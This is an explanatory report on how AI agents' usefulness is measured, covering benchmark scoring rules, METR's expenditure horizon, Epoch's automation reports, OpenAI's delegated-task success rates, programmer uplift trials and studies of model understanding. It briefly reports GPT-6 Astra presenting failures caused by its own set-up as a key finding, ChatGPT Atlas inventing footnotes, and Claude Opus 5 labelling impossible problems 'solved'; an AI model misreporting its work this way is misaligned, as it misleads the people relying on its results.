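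*Agents' Last Exam* has two overall scores, and *RSIAgent* (2026) gives formulas for both. If sᵢ is the score on task i and there are N tasks:

Partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

A model that scores 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0 on four tasks has a partial score of 62.5% and a binary score of 25%.

This difference explains most of a puzzling gap in the results for Claude Fable 5. Sun and colleagues report 22.0% for it, while OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra gives it 48.7%. Sun and colleagues' results by difficulty are:

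| Tier | Tasks | Full passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 34.3% | 63.4% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 20.9% | 34.1% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 5.2% |

The 22.0% is the share of tasks fully passed across all three tiers. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes OpenAI's measure as partial credit over 122 tasks, which is the number in the first two tiers. Fable 5 fully passed about 28% of those tasks and averaged about 50% with partial credit. So leaving out the hardest tier raises the result by about six points, and partial credit raises it by about another 22. The difference between 50% and OpenAI's 48.7% is small enough to come from a different run or different settings.

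The scoring rule can also change which system ranks higher. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and in one of their own. Codex had more full passes (24.0% against 23.0%), but their own scaffold had a higher average score on the first two tiers (about 56% against 52%). Which measure is more useful depends on how easily someone can finish the work. A client may need only a few minutes to fix a spreadsheet that scores 0.9, or may never find what is wrong with it.

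Models have continued to improve on the partial-credit measure. In OpenAI's September table, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6%, Claude Opus 5 scored 55.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had gained another 5.2 points over GPT-6 Astra while costing less than a third as much. That put it 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, at 5% of Fable 5.2's cost. But Fable 5.2's score covers only 113 tasks, because the leaderboard left out nine on which another model had taken over. Even with full marks on all nine, Fable 5.2 would still be about 2.5 points behind.

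### The expenditure horizon

Cost matters even more for tasks with no natural stopping point, such as making a program faster. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon for such work, defined as the budget at which an agent and human experts achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the experts on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The measure assumes that agents find easy gains cheaply but stop finding new ones sooner than people do.

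METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small language model on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. In an earlier note, METR (2026) classified the records by where their ideas came from. Some applied published techniques, but others used original ones, including a training method called Muon that developers have since widely adopted.

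To estimate the cost of human progress, METR asked two leading contributors about six of their records. These had taken about 140 hours and produced a total speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. The contributors spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from its code. The model's estimates were too low for the six records METR could check, and correcting for this gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

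If A(x) is the percentage speedup an agent has achieved after spending x dollars, the expenditure horizon is the point where the two curves cross:

A(x) = x / 2,500

METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, and started them from a record training time of about 86 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300, which corresponds to a speedup of about 1.3%. Its final speedup was about 1.5%, or just over a second, whereas $10,000 of human work should produce about 4%. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their recorded gains disappeared when METR timed their programs again. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of changes and keeps the fastest will pick some that only looked faster by chance.

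The contest's maintainer would have accepted the changes that produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He admired GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data, but thought most of the changes were minor adjustments that would not help with other models. He rejected some as too specific to the contest, such as ending the training as soon as the model first reached the target.

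The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, the horizons would fall to $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5, reversing their order. At $10,000 for each 1%, they would be $14,400 and $9,400. The agents' own costs probably matter less. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the spending, and METR thinks its set-up wasted much of it, but cheaper experiments would not have given the agents better ideas. A buyer also can't double the gain by running an agent twice, because the second run would mostly find the same easy improvements.

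These results are compatible with Redwood Research's estimate that models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what people would cost. That estimate covers tasks that the models can do about half the time, whereas in the speedrun people had already found most of the easy improvements, and some of the recent records came from AI. An agent can be very cheap for ordinary programming and still be poor value for a further 1% improvement to a program that experts have been refining for two years.

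METR concludes that agents working alone had made little difference to progress on NanoGPT, where human effort had been worth about $250,000. The test did not cover people working with agents, who might do better than either alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that it also excluded Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. If agents' returns stop falling faster than people's, the two curves may never cross, in which case there would be no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, that research would be automated by many definitions.

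### From finished tasks to whole jobs

Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval, the RLI and APEX-Agents to track real usefulness. The tests cover a wide range of paid work, and a model that does better on them should save professionals more time. But they think the tasks are so self-contained that even a very high score wouldn't show that a model can do a whole job.

OpenAI has been similarly cautious about GDPval, and CoinGeek quotes its view that most jobs involve more than tasks someone can write down. Transformer noticed the same limit in the first results, where models did well when the prompt contained everything they needed and less well in occupations that depend on building relationships or working out what a client really wants.

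The RLI comes closest to testing a complete piece of paid work, but it excludes projects that required contact with the client. It covers only the work from a complete brief to the first finished version. A freelance interior designer also has to find the customer, ask what they like, agree a price and revise the drawings when they change their mind. Brand and Burnham want tests that cover more of this process in the messy conditions of a real workplace, and Epoch AI has since tried models on its own staff's work.

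## Results from workplaces: Epoch, OpenAI and software developers

Epoch AI, OpenAI and METR have all measured AI on work that people were doing anyway. Epoch tried models on its own staff's tasks, OpenAI counted how often its researchers' agents completed their assigned tasks, and METR timed programmers with and without AI. These tasks are real work rather than an approximation of it, but they are harder to grade than benchmark tasks and change from month to month.

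### Three tasks from one researcher's job

In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate part of his own job. Models had matched professionals on GDPval soon after its release, but Ho saw little effect on the economy. He suspected that tests designed for quick, regular grading could cover only well-defined tasks. For *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), he chose three real tasks, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one, and asked himself whether he would use the result.

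One task was to rebuild the web page for GATE, Epoch's economic model of automation, which has more than 40 parameters and can be unstable. Claude Code had the academic paper, the original page and descriptions of the graphs. It quickly built a working site that looked good, but many of the site's predictions were far from the real model's. Claude Code also left out features, such as a mode for comparing different settings. Ho guessed that someone who knew the paper would need several days to rebuild the page.

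For another task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025, a topic Ho had already written an article on. Its first draft had no graphs or links to sources and ignored some of the survey's questions. Ho gave it about 40 comments over two rounds. The revised versions had graphs, but some of the graphs had misplaced text, and the article still contained inaccuracies and unexplained terms. None of these faults was serious alone, but together they made Ho prefer to start from scratch.

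The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform. Ho finds this boring and needs about two hours for it. Claude's browser extension had trouble copying the text and eventually read it one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

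Ho put the chance that AI could do each task by the end of 2026 at 10% for building the web page, 5% for writing the article and 10% for the publishing. He expected even odds on all three by early 2029 at the latest. He thought the article would be the last of the three that AI could do, although he finds writing much easier than building the web page. He could have got better results with more effort, but he wanted to test AI as he actually used it.

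He also doubted that he would lose his job if AI succeeded at all three, because he would move on to whatever AI still couldn't do. For example, Epoch's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If Claude wrote better ones, the staff would focus on following the conversation and asking good follow-up questions.

### The Epoch Automation Reports

Epoch later expanded Ho's experiment into a collection of tasks called the Epoch Automation Reports. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on five categories of work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models had to find context and use tools, as employees do. Each task has a rubric listing what Epoch would expect of an employee's work, and a model's score is the share of those items that its work satisfies. A score of 100%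 means that Epoch would be happy to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on how much text they could process too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them. A reader could easily miss this mistake because the numbers were real.

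In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic after seeing many examples of Epoch's style. It produced a graph with too much information to communicate anything clearly. An Epoch designer given the same task drew a clean, simple chart. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

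The models may be satisfying the easier items, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to automating these tasks. The models could suggest promising research directions, for instance, but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for changes.

Even when all the items in a rubric are equally hard, a model can have a good average score and produce very little usable work. Suppose a task has ten items and a model has a 65% chance of satisfying each one independently. It will satisfy all ten in about 1% of its attempts. If the chance per item rises to 90%, it will do so in 35% of attempts, and at 99%, in 90% of them. In real tasks, models tend to satisfy or miss items together, so the numbers would be less extreme. But a model's rubric score can still rise a long way before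 an employer can stop checking its work, and the last few points may matter more than all the earlier ones.

Hong and colleagues think this threshold may explain why AI's economic effects lag behind its benchmark scores. One task, making basic charts, has already crossed it. Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so Epoch removed the task from the evaluation and now partly automates it in its daily work. Removing such tasks lowers the average score, which then describes only the part of Epoch's work that AI can't yet take over.

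On 17 November 2026, Epoch published results for newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability. Because the standard is either met or not, this result can't show how much closer the new models came to meeting it than earlier ones.

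Epoch's results also don't show how well the models would do office work in general. Epoch is a single research organisation that sets its own standard, and much of its work depends on judgment and taste. A company that mostly needs routine charts might already find the models good enough.

### OpenAI's record of delegated tasks

OpenAI can draw on far more cases because its researchers use coding agents throughout the day. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, estimates how often those agents complete a task on their own.

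| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, the agents were doing better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Their success also varied greatly with the kind of work. The figures below come from OpenAI and from a Russian news article about its data, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

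| Kind of task | Completed by the agent alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run checks a model's progress as it learns, and reports any problems. Inference code runs a finished model, and serving code delivers its answers to users. One likely reason for the gap is that inference and serving code must be fast as well as correct, and must fit into a large existing system. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader groups of work between August and October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

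OpenAI had described its basic method on 6 September, in an earlier report also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents and judged whether each task had succeeded and how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, and any point on its chart that represented fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI updated the method for November, so some details may have changed.

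The lengths are therefore estimates, whereas METR pays people to do most of its tasks and times them. Estimation errors may make the agents look better at long tasks than they are. If researchers delegate many more one-hour tasks than six-hour ones, the classifier will probably mistake more short tasks for long ones than the other way round. The four-to-eight-hour group would then include some shorter, easier tasks.

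Leaving out uncertain outcomes could distort the rates in either direction. Suppose 100 of 150 sessions have a clear outcome and 46 of those succeeded, so the measured rate is 46%. If ten of the other 50 succeeded, the true rate is 37%, and if 35 did, it is 54%. Researchers who abandon a failed attempt may leave less evidence than those who use the result, which would make the published rate too high. The classifier can also count a task as a success before anyone has found the mistakes. TechRadar reports that work that appears complete sometimes needs substantial correction.

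The September and November figures measure different things too. In September, OpenAI counted a task as a success even if the researcher had stepped in to help, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. In November, it reported the share of tasks that agents completed without help. Combining the two sets of figures into one trend will underestimate progress, because the November standard is stricter.

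OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", one that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, because a system in this role can ask a human for help.

### When the mix of tasks changes

OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference-code tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the work to three-fifths, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%, even though the agents haven't improved at either kind of task.

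A change in the mix of tasks can also hide progress. Suppose agents improve from 60% to 79% on monitoring and from 10% to 25% on inference code. Researchers trust them more as a result and delegate much more of the difficult inference code, so monitoring falls from 80% of the delegated work to 30%. The overall success rate then falls from 50% to 41%, even though the agents improved at both kinds of work.

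Both changes seem to have happened at OpenAI. Between January and August, its researchers used agents more in every category of work, notably for technical help and monitoring training runs. Agents succeed most often at these two kinds of task, so this shift would have raised the average success rate. Researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes the effect of the longer ones, but a three-hour planning task may still be much harder for an agent than three hours of monitoring.

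These two effects may partly cancel out, and the published rates don't show which is larger. OpenAI could find out by weighting each kind of task by its share in March when averaging every month's success rates, or by running March's models on a sample of October's tasks. Without such a comparison, the doubling for two-to-four-hour tasks is good evidence that agents became more useful for the work they received, but weaker evidence of how much the models improved.

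The rates also can't be applied to research as a whole, because researchers choose what to delegate and presumably keep much of the work they expect agents to get wrong. High-level planning is still only a tiny share of what the agents write.

### Google's figure

Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam infers from the chart that Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. Naam's comparable figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, and both are far below what forecasters had extrapolated from benchmarks.

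A system that completes almost half of its three-hour tasks can still be this unreliable on short ones. OpenAI's October success rates fall from 46% to 35% when task length doubles, a 37% drop in the odds of success. METR found a similarly shallow decline for Claude Opus 4.6. If the same slope held for shorter tasks, and we treat all tasks in the two-to-four-hour group as three hours long, OpenAI's agents would reach 80% success at about 17 minutes. This estimate is rough because it fits a curve to only two points, but it is close to Naam's.

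The difference between nine minutes and 16 is not good evidence that OpenAI's agents are better than Google's. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The two companies' researchers also delegate different work. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the company's agents are improving as quickly as OpenAI's.

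### METR's trial of 2025

Neither company's success rates can show how much time the agents save, because they include no comparison with the same work done without AI. METR made that comparison in a randomised trial published in July 2025. The sixteen programmers who took part contributed regularly to large open-source projects and had an average of five years' experience on their project. They listed 246 bug fixes, features and other tasks that they would have done anyway, which took about two hours each on average.

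For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Because every programmer did some tasks with AI and some without, differences in their skill could not explain the result. When AI was allowed, most used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they recorded their screens while working.

On average, tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 39% longer. They had expected a 24% reduction, and afterwards they still believed AI had reduced their time by 20%. Outside experts had predicted larger reductions, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning researchers.

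These were unusually difficult conditions for AI. The programmers knew their projects very well and had to meet standards that nobody had fully written down. Many had never used Cursor before. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, but still had to write the prompts, wait for the answers and read the code they rejected. The trial shows that AI in early 2025 slowed down a small group of experts on code they knew well, but not how it affected beginners or people new to a project.

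The gap between what the programmers believed about their speed and what was measured still matters now that the tools are much better. They had recently finished the tasks and knew which ones they had done with AI, but were still wrong about whether it had made them faster. A company that asks its staff how much time AI saves them could easily get similarly mistaken answers.

### The follow-up and the tasks that programmers kept back

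METR began a similar trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial needed an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits needed an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference. But METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models make software developers materially faster.

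METR's reason is that some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the trial, and others held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, because METR might have required them to do those tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR they had held tasks back.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it would save 25% of the total time. If the programmer keeps three of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving on the remaining seven falls to 14%. Randomly assigning those seven to be done with or without AI doesn't correct this underestimate, because the other three never entered the trial.

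This explanation assumes that programmers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. If their guesses were no better than chance, withholding tasks would do little to bias the result. Programmers in the 2025 trial misjudged AI's overall effect, but a programmer may be far too optimistic about AI in general and still know that it is better at writing tests than at changing an old and complicated part of the program. METR's view that the speedup was larger is therefore reasonable, but METR can't tell from its data how much larger.

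Task times are also hard to measure when programmers run several agents at once. Suppose someone starts four agents on four tasks, and all four tasks are finished three hours later. The trial may record three hours for each task, although the programmer may have spent only 40 minutes on each. METR now considers this design unreliable and is changing it. One alternative is to have software read transcripts of the agents' work and estimate how much time was saved.

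Task selection biases METR's and OpenAI's results in opposite directions. Programmers withheld tasks that suited AI from METR's trial, so it underestimated AI's benefit. OpenAI's researchers delegate tasks that they think suit AI, so their agents' success rate is probably higher than it would be on all their work.

### Success, uplift and output

The success rate on delegated tasks is the share of assigned work that an agent completes. Uplift is the difference AI makes to people's speed or output. Both are distinct from an organisation's final output, such as a working product or, for an AI laboratory, a better model.

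How much an agent's successes speed up work depends on how long people spend giving instructions, checking results and redoing failures. Suppose a programmer gives an agent ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and can't reuse any of its work on the tasks it fails. Each failure then still takes two hours to redo, on top of the time spent instructing the agent and checking its results.

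| | Success rate | Instructing and checking | Redoing failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | none | none | none | 20 hours |
| Agent A, one hour per task | 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| Agent A, half an hour per task | 50% | 5 hours | 10 hours | 15 hours |
| Agent B, 100 minutes per task | 70% | 16 hours 40 minutes | 6 hours | 22 hours 40 minutes |

Agent A completes half of the tasks but saves no time at first. Quicker checks then save five hours, although its success rate stays the same. Agent B completes more of the tasks but makes the programmer slower, because its mistakes are harder to find. An agent may also fail every task by a strict standard and still save time if its drafts are easy to repair. Some of the work that scored 65% at Epoch may have been easy to repair.

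OpenAI's published evidence of uplift is mostly indirect. The median researcher's daily use of agents was worth more than $600 at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October, and the heaviest tenth of users reached at least $23,000. These figures measure consumption, and OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, but they do show that researchers find plenty of work for the agents. So does the drop in requests for technical help. Researchers now post fewer of them in one of the main support channels, and attendance has fallen at several teams' troubleshooting office hours. One team has stopped holding office hours to concentrate on other improvements.

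OpenAI asked researchers in a survey what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. METR's trial is a reason not to infer a speedup from such answers. But the researchers have used these agents every day for months, and their preference is nearly unanimous, so it is hard to believe the agents are useless to them.

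Uplift can rise without much change in output if something else limits the work. Suppose a research project takes ten days, four for writing code and six for waiting while a model trains. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the project takes eight days, so the team can complete 25% more projects in the same time. Even if coding took no time, each project would still take six days. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and thinks computing power may become a more important limit.

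Output can also rise without any uplift from AI, because a company can hire more people or buy more computers. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, and agent use rose over the same period, but so did the available computing power. Documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because OpenAI hired new staff and moved existing researchers into that work. Neither figure isolates the contribution of AI. More experiments also may not lead to better models if the additional ones test weaker ideas.

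Researchers at OpenAI still see choosing ideas as mostly their own job. Those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. Infobae reports that one researcher credited Codex with key insights, while another had the main idea but couldn't make it work well until Codex suggested a change. One such suggestion could matter more to the finished model than hundreds of successfully monitored training runs, but it would hardly change the success rate.

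METR's redacted study of Anthropic tried to estimate AI's effect on output there. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's conclusion that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions are redacted, so outsiders can't fully check how METR separated the effect of AI from that of money and computing power.

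## Whether models understand the concepts they use

Good work on a task is evidence that a model understands the concepts involved. The strength of this evidence depends on what else could have produced the work, a question philosophers were debating decades before language models existed.

### A machine that only looks up its answers

In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass without any intelligence. Its programmers would start with a list of every conversation that people could type in an hour. The list would be enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. The programmers would keep only the conversations in which one side always replies sensibly. After each message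 from the judge, the machine would find the conversations that begin with the exchange so far, pick one at random and type its next line.

This machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who seems to play brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once, but is only copying each one's moves against the other.

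Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, though the process doesn't have to be like ours. If Martians wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, Block would call them intelligent even if their minds worked very differently. He rules out only certain processes, such as looking up replies.

One objection is that the list would be too long. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that he is criticizing a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. That definition fails if an unintelligent machine could satisfy it, even if nobody could ever build the machine.

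The computer scientist Stuart Shieber asked how long a test such a machine could pass if it had to obey the laws of physics. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, estimates that English speech carries about 16.7 bits of information per second. Each extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by 2^16.7, or about 100,000. With S bits of storage, the longest test the machine could pass, in seconds, is:

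t = log₂ S / 16.7

A machine that answers from stored replies could keep up a Turing Test for 37 seconds if its store were as large as the universe and held one bit in each of the smallest volumes physicists use. The limit falls to 27 seconds once the time signals take to cross the store is included. With a store one mile in radius and a more realistic density, the machine would last less than six seconds. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber concludes that a test this short is not a Turing Test.

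Both arguments can be right. Giving sensible replies is not the same thing as being intelligent, but an hour of them is excellent evidence that they don't come from a lookup table. By Shieber's formula, a language model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, could hold enough replies for only 2.6 seconds of conversation. So a model that converses sensibly for an hour must be working out most of its replies somehow.

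A model that scores well on a test could still have memorised the answers to a few hundred public questions, as some models did with SWE-bench Verified. It could also rely on shortcuts that give the right answer in most cases but fail in others. Three studies from 2025 looked for these failures.

### Defining a concept and using it

A school can test a pupil's grasp of a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus with the same mistake. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out that an exam designed around human mistakes may not show whether a model understands a concept.

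They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*. A small set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation f that a person might hold:

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers all the keystone questions about a concept correctly must have the concept, but a model could do the same and still make mistakes elsewhere that no person would make. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of legend.

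GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write in that scheme, it used words that didn't rhyme, and it then seemed to recognise that they didn't. Suppose the first three lines of a verse end in "night", "shore" and "light". A person who knows that "stone" doesn't rhyme with "shore" but still ends the fourth line with "stone" has probably misunderstood the scheme, and will explain it wrongly too.

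The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the tasks that involved writing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. They also misjudged whether an example fitted the concept about 27% of the time. The study reports this last rate as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing, which gets half of these yes-or-no questions wrong.

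The models were also inconsistent. Each one wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept, then classified it in a separate query as one or the other. GPT-4o's answers conflicted in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini's in fewer than 2%. But consistency didn't guarantee correct use. DeepSeek-R1 was almost as consistent as o3-mini but failed 52% of its editing tasks.

In another test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and then marked their own answers. Claude wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answered that the two people were third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong. The answer was right, because their closest shared ancestors are their great-great-grandparents. Mancoridis and colleagues count such cases as failures of understanding, whether the mistake is in the answer or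 the marking, because a model that grasped the concept would have recognised the correct answer.

The weakest part of the study is its comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they don't report how often people fail the same tasks. Some of the tasks are open to dispute, such as deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet.

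One result supports the claim that exams designed for people work less well on models. When Mancoridis and colleagues required a correct definition and several correct judgments, the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions, whereas a teacher would expect a pupil who had passed the same checks to do well.

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on 2026 models. The closest recent study is Yang and Wang's *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), which gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. In half of the problems, the load or speed exceeded the limit at which the beam would collapse or the disk would burst, so the model should have replied that it couldn't solve the problem. Separate questions tested whether the model could calculate that limit.

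| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected | Possible beams solved | Limits calculated precisely enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
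| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 18 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 18 | 19 of 20 | 9 of 10 |

Given a beam loaded 30% beyond its collapse load, Opus 5 noted that the load was too high, then gave the bending moment that would remain after unloading and labelled the problem "solved". Yet when Yang and Wang asked only whether a load or speed was possible, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible design in a new set and none of the possible ones.

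The answer format may partly explain the errors. Three of the four quantities requested for each beam still had valid values after a collapse, and one label had to cover all four. But despite this format, the best models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rejected all 70 impossible designs in the main and finer-grained tests, including some only 0.01% over the limit, and rejected none of the 70 possible ones. So some 2026 models still had a gap between knowing a limit and applying it, while others showed no such gap on this test.

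Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found that Claude Fable 5.2's weaknesses had shifted from simple errors to lapses of taste and judgment, which may be harder to count. While building a website about a course that the poet W. H. Auden taught, the model confidently explained why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered without considering what Auden had said about it. This is one user's impression, but an exam that asked for definitions would not have revealed the problem.

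### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to many other things. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

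Researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. The model had 109 million parameters, and its training data contained only coordinates, not text. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation in the data.

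Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the transformer had based its predictions on this law, it should have needed only a few examples to learn to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small sample of true forces, but its predictions for the rest were poor. They then used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The search method was not at fault, because it found Newton's law every time when applied to a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

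Models trained on the board game Othello had a similar weakness. Their top-ranked moves were legal more than 99% of the time. But when some of the models had to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. They had apparently tracked only as much of the board as they needed to choose a legal move.

These results show that a model can make near-perfect predictions without having learned the law behind the data. They don't show what a frontier language model has learned, because such a model was trained on textbooks that state Newton's law and can write a program to test it.

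Vafa and colleagues also ran a trial with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions, with the size of the force at only ten of them, and had to predict the missing values. The prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces. In one example, the planet's distance from its sun falls from 27.0 to 25.6 astronomical units. By Newton's law, the force should rise by a factor of (27.0/25.6)², or about 11%. A model that recognised the pattern could have filled in every gap this way, but most of the predictions were poor. All three models could surely have stated the law if asked, so this looks like another gap between knowing a rule and applying it. But the trial was very small, and nobody seems to have repeated it with 2026 models.

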